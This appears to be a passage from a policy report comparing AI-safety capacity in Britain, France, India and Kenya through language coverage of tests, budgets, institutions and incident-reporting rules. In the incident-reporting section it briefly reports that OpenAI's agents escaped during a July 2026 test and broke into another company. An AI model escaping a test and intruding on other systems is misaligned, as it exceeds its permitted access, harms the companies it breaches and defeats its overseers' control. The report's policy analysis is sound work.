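Kenya's strategy acknowledges a shortage of specialists and proposes to recruit abroad, with changes to work visas. The Lokmat Times reports that India is supporting more than 8,000 undergraduates, 5,000 postgraduates and 500 doctoral students. Most of them will not be able to test an advanced model for some years, and many will take other jobs. The International Science Council found that most of the money for AI research in Kenya comes from foreign governments and multinational companies. A study of model safety carried out in Nairobi but paid for by an American company would be missing from any count of Kenyan public spending.

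Countries also need tests in different numbers of languages, so two institutes could each report "one model tested" after very different amounts of work. The agents in the Network's third exercise faced 156 tasks on fraud and data leaks in each language. A British institute that ran these tasks only in English would have 156 results to check. An Indian institute that ran them in all 22 languages listed in India's constitution would have 3,432, and if human graders have the final say, each result needs a grader who reads its language.

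India could save work by testing in only two or three languages, but it might miss the worst failures. The Network's automatic judges were least reliable in Hindi, Telugu and Kiswahili, the languages that matter most to India and Kenya.

Kenya's contact point submitted the OECD entry on the country's AI strategy, while an OECD analyst wrote the present entry on Britain's institute, *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). The analyst dated the change of name to January 2025, a month too early, and evidently nobody at the institute corrected it, although Britain has the most staff of the four countries, with over a hundred in technical roles. Two entries are too few to compare the two governments' diligence. Reporting is a greater burden for a small ministry, because the official who fills in the form may also be the one who is supposed to be drafting the policy.

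### Comparing a country with its own past

A country's languages and legal system seldom change from year to year, so comparing it with its own past removes many of these difficulties. In India, for example, the IndiaAI Mission spent ₹19.24 crore in 2024–25. The government budgeted ₹2,000 crore for 2025–26 and later cut its estimate to ₹800 crore. It budgeted ₹1,000 crore for 2026–27.

From these figures, an Indian minister could truthfully announce a 42-fold increase in one year, and an opposition member could truthfully reply that the mission was expected to spend only 40 per cent of that year's budget. Readers don't need to know what a British institute costs to see from the whole series that the programme started slowly and is now growing, though it is still far behind the ₹10,300 crore promised over five years.

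The Takshashila Institution also reports that the mission has disbursed more than ₹1,100 crore in computing subsidies, which is more than the mission's total spending for both years in the table of accounts. The government may have approved some of that money but not yet paid it.

Kenya's government released a roadmap for its national AI strategy on 31 December 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National AI Strategy 2025-2030 Implementation Roadmap*. Draft policies and the AI bill followed in 2026, and then the Senate committee turned against the bill. Someone who read only the OECD entry from April would know about the strategy but not about the committee's opposition to the bill.

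France's progress is hard to measure because it is hard to find a fixed plan to compare it with. The Court of Auditors found that the government launched the 2023–25 phase of its AI strategy without evaluating the previous one, and that the priorities, budget and timetable then differed greatly from those it had announced. INESIA dates only from January 2025, so there is little history to compare.

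Britain has the longest record, but its categories keep changing. The October 2026 budget provided a single £500 million sum for testing advanced AI, for cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Next year's total could therefore rise steeply without funding any more testing.

Comparing a country with its own past also can't show whether it is doing enough. If Kenya went from two officials who can test a model to four in a year, its capacity would double, which is good progress for Kenya. But at the pace Narayan described to Parliament, the cyber tasks that AI can complete would grow more than fivefold in the same year.

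### Comparing countries of similar means

Britain and France are an obvious pair to compare because they have similar populations and incomes, and the British government groups them together. In April 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, named France, Germany and Canada as fellow "middle powers" on AI security, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

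Britain and France are roughly equal in wealth, which makes their other differences easier to see. Britain put its testers into one institute, while France linked four existing bodies through INESIA. Britain relies on agreements with companies, while France can rely on EU law. If both governments published what they spent on tests and when they finished them, readers could begin to see whether a single institute works faster than a partnership. At present, France has no published figure for INESIA to compare with Britain's £66 million.

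India and Kenya are harder to compare. Their incomes per head were close in 2024, at between $2,000 and $3,000 a year, but India's economy is about thirty times as large. Income per head is a sensible measure of how many schools can afford computers. The size of the whole economy matters more for testing advanced models, because a test costs about the same in a country of 50 million people as in one of 1.4 billion. India can pay for a large institute with a tiny share of its budget, but Kenya would need a much larger share.

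Kenya would need to be compared with countries of similar size. It is the only African member of the Network, so most of those countries would have taken no part in the joint tests. This could be a fairer way to judge Kenya's policies, but it would hide how far Kenya and the others are from being able to test an advanced model themselves.

### Asking what a state can do

The questions so far rest on the assumption that a country with a safety institute is better prepared than one without. Another approach is to ask whether a country can find out about a serious AI incident within days, a function that any state might perform.

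Kenya would rank last in a comparison of institutions, but it compares better on incident reporting. The Data Protection Act gives an organisation 72 hours to tell the regulator about a breach of personal data that puts people at real risk. Britain has the same deadline for such breaches. India has been stricter since 2022, when its computer emergency team, CERT-In, began requiring organisations to report cyber incidents, including attacks on AI systems, within six hours. These rules can bring an incident to the government's attention even if no official has a dedicated AI role.

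They have a large gap, though. If an AI agent escapes during a test at one American company and breaks into another, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, those rules may not oblige anyone to tell the British, Indian or Kenyan governments when no data from their countries is involved. The AI Act comes closer, because it requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", wherever they have their headquarters. But the reports go to the AI Office in Brussels, so the French government may still not know about an incident.

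Britain does surprisingly badly on incident reporting for a country with such a strong institute. Reporting is not compulsory, as the business committee noted, and in October the government was still considering how companies might report serious AI incidents and near misses. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill will require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but ministers have promised only to review whether government services should be covered. Those services include the Department for Work and Pensions, which suffered an attack in November that Burnham believes AI tools made possible.

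Asking about functions also gives countries credit for capacity they borrow. Burnham has offered other countries the expertise of Britain's institute, so Kenya might have a model tested in Kiswahili without building its own institute. But the lender can withdraw that capacity, as Britain found in September. It would therefore be better to ask both whether the state can get a test done and whose permission it needs.

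This method loses detail about the work. A "yes" on incident reporting does not show how good a country's testers are or how much they cost, and a deadline in law does not prove that companies meet it. Governments could make the answer checkable by adding dates. For the July incident, each of the four could publish the date its officials first learned what had happened and who told them. Kenya could answer that as easily as Britain, and it would be acceptable for either to report that its officials had read about it in the news.
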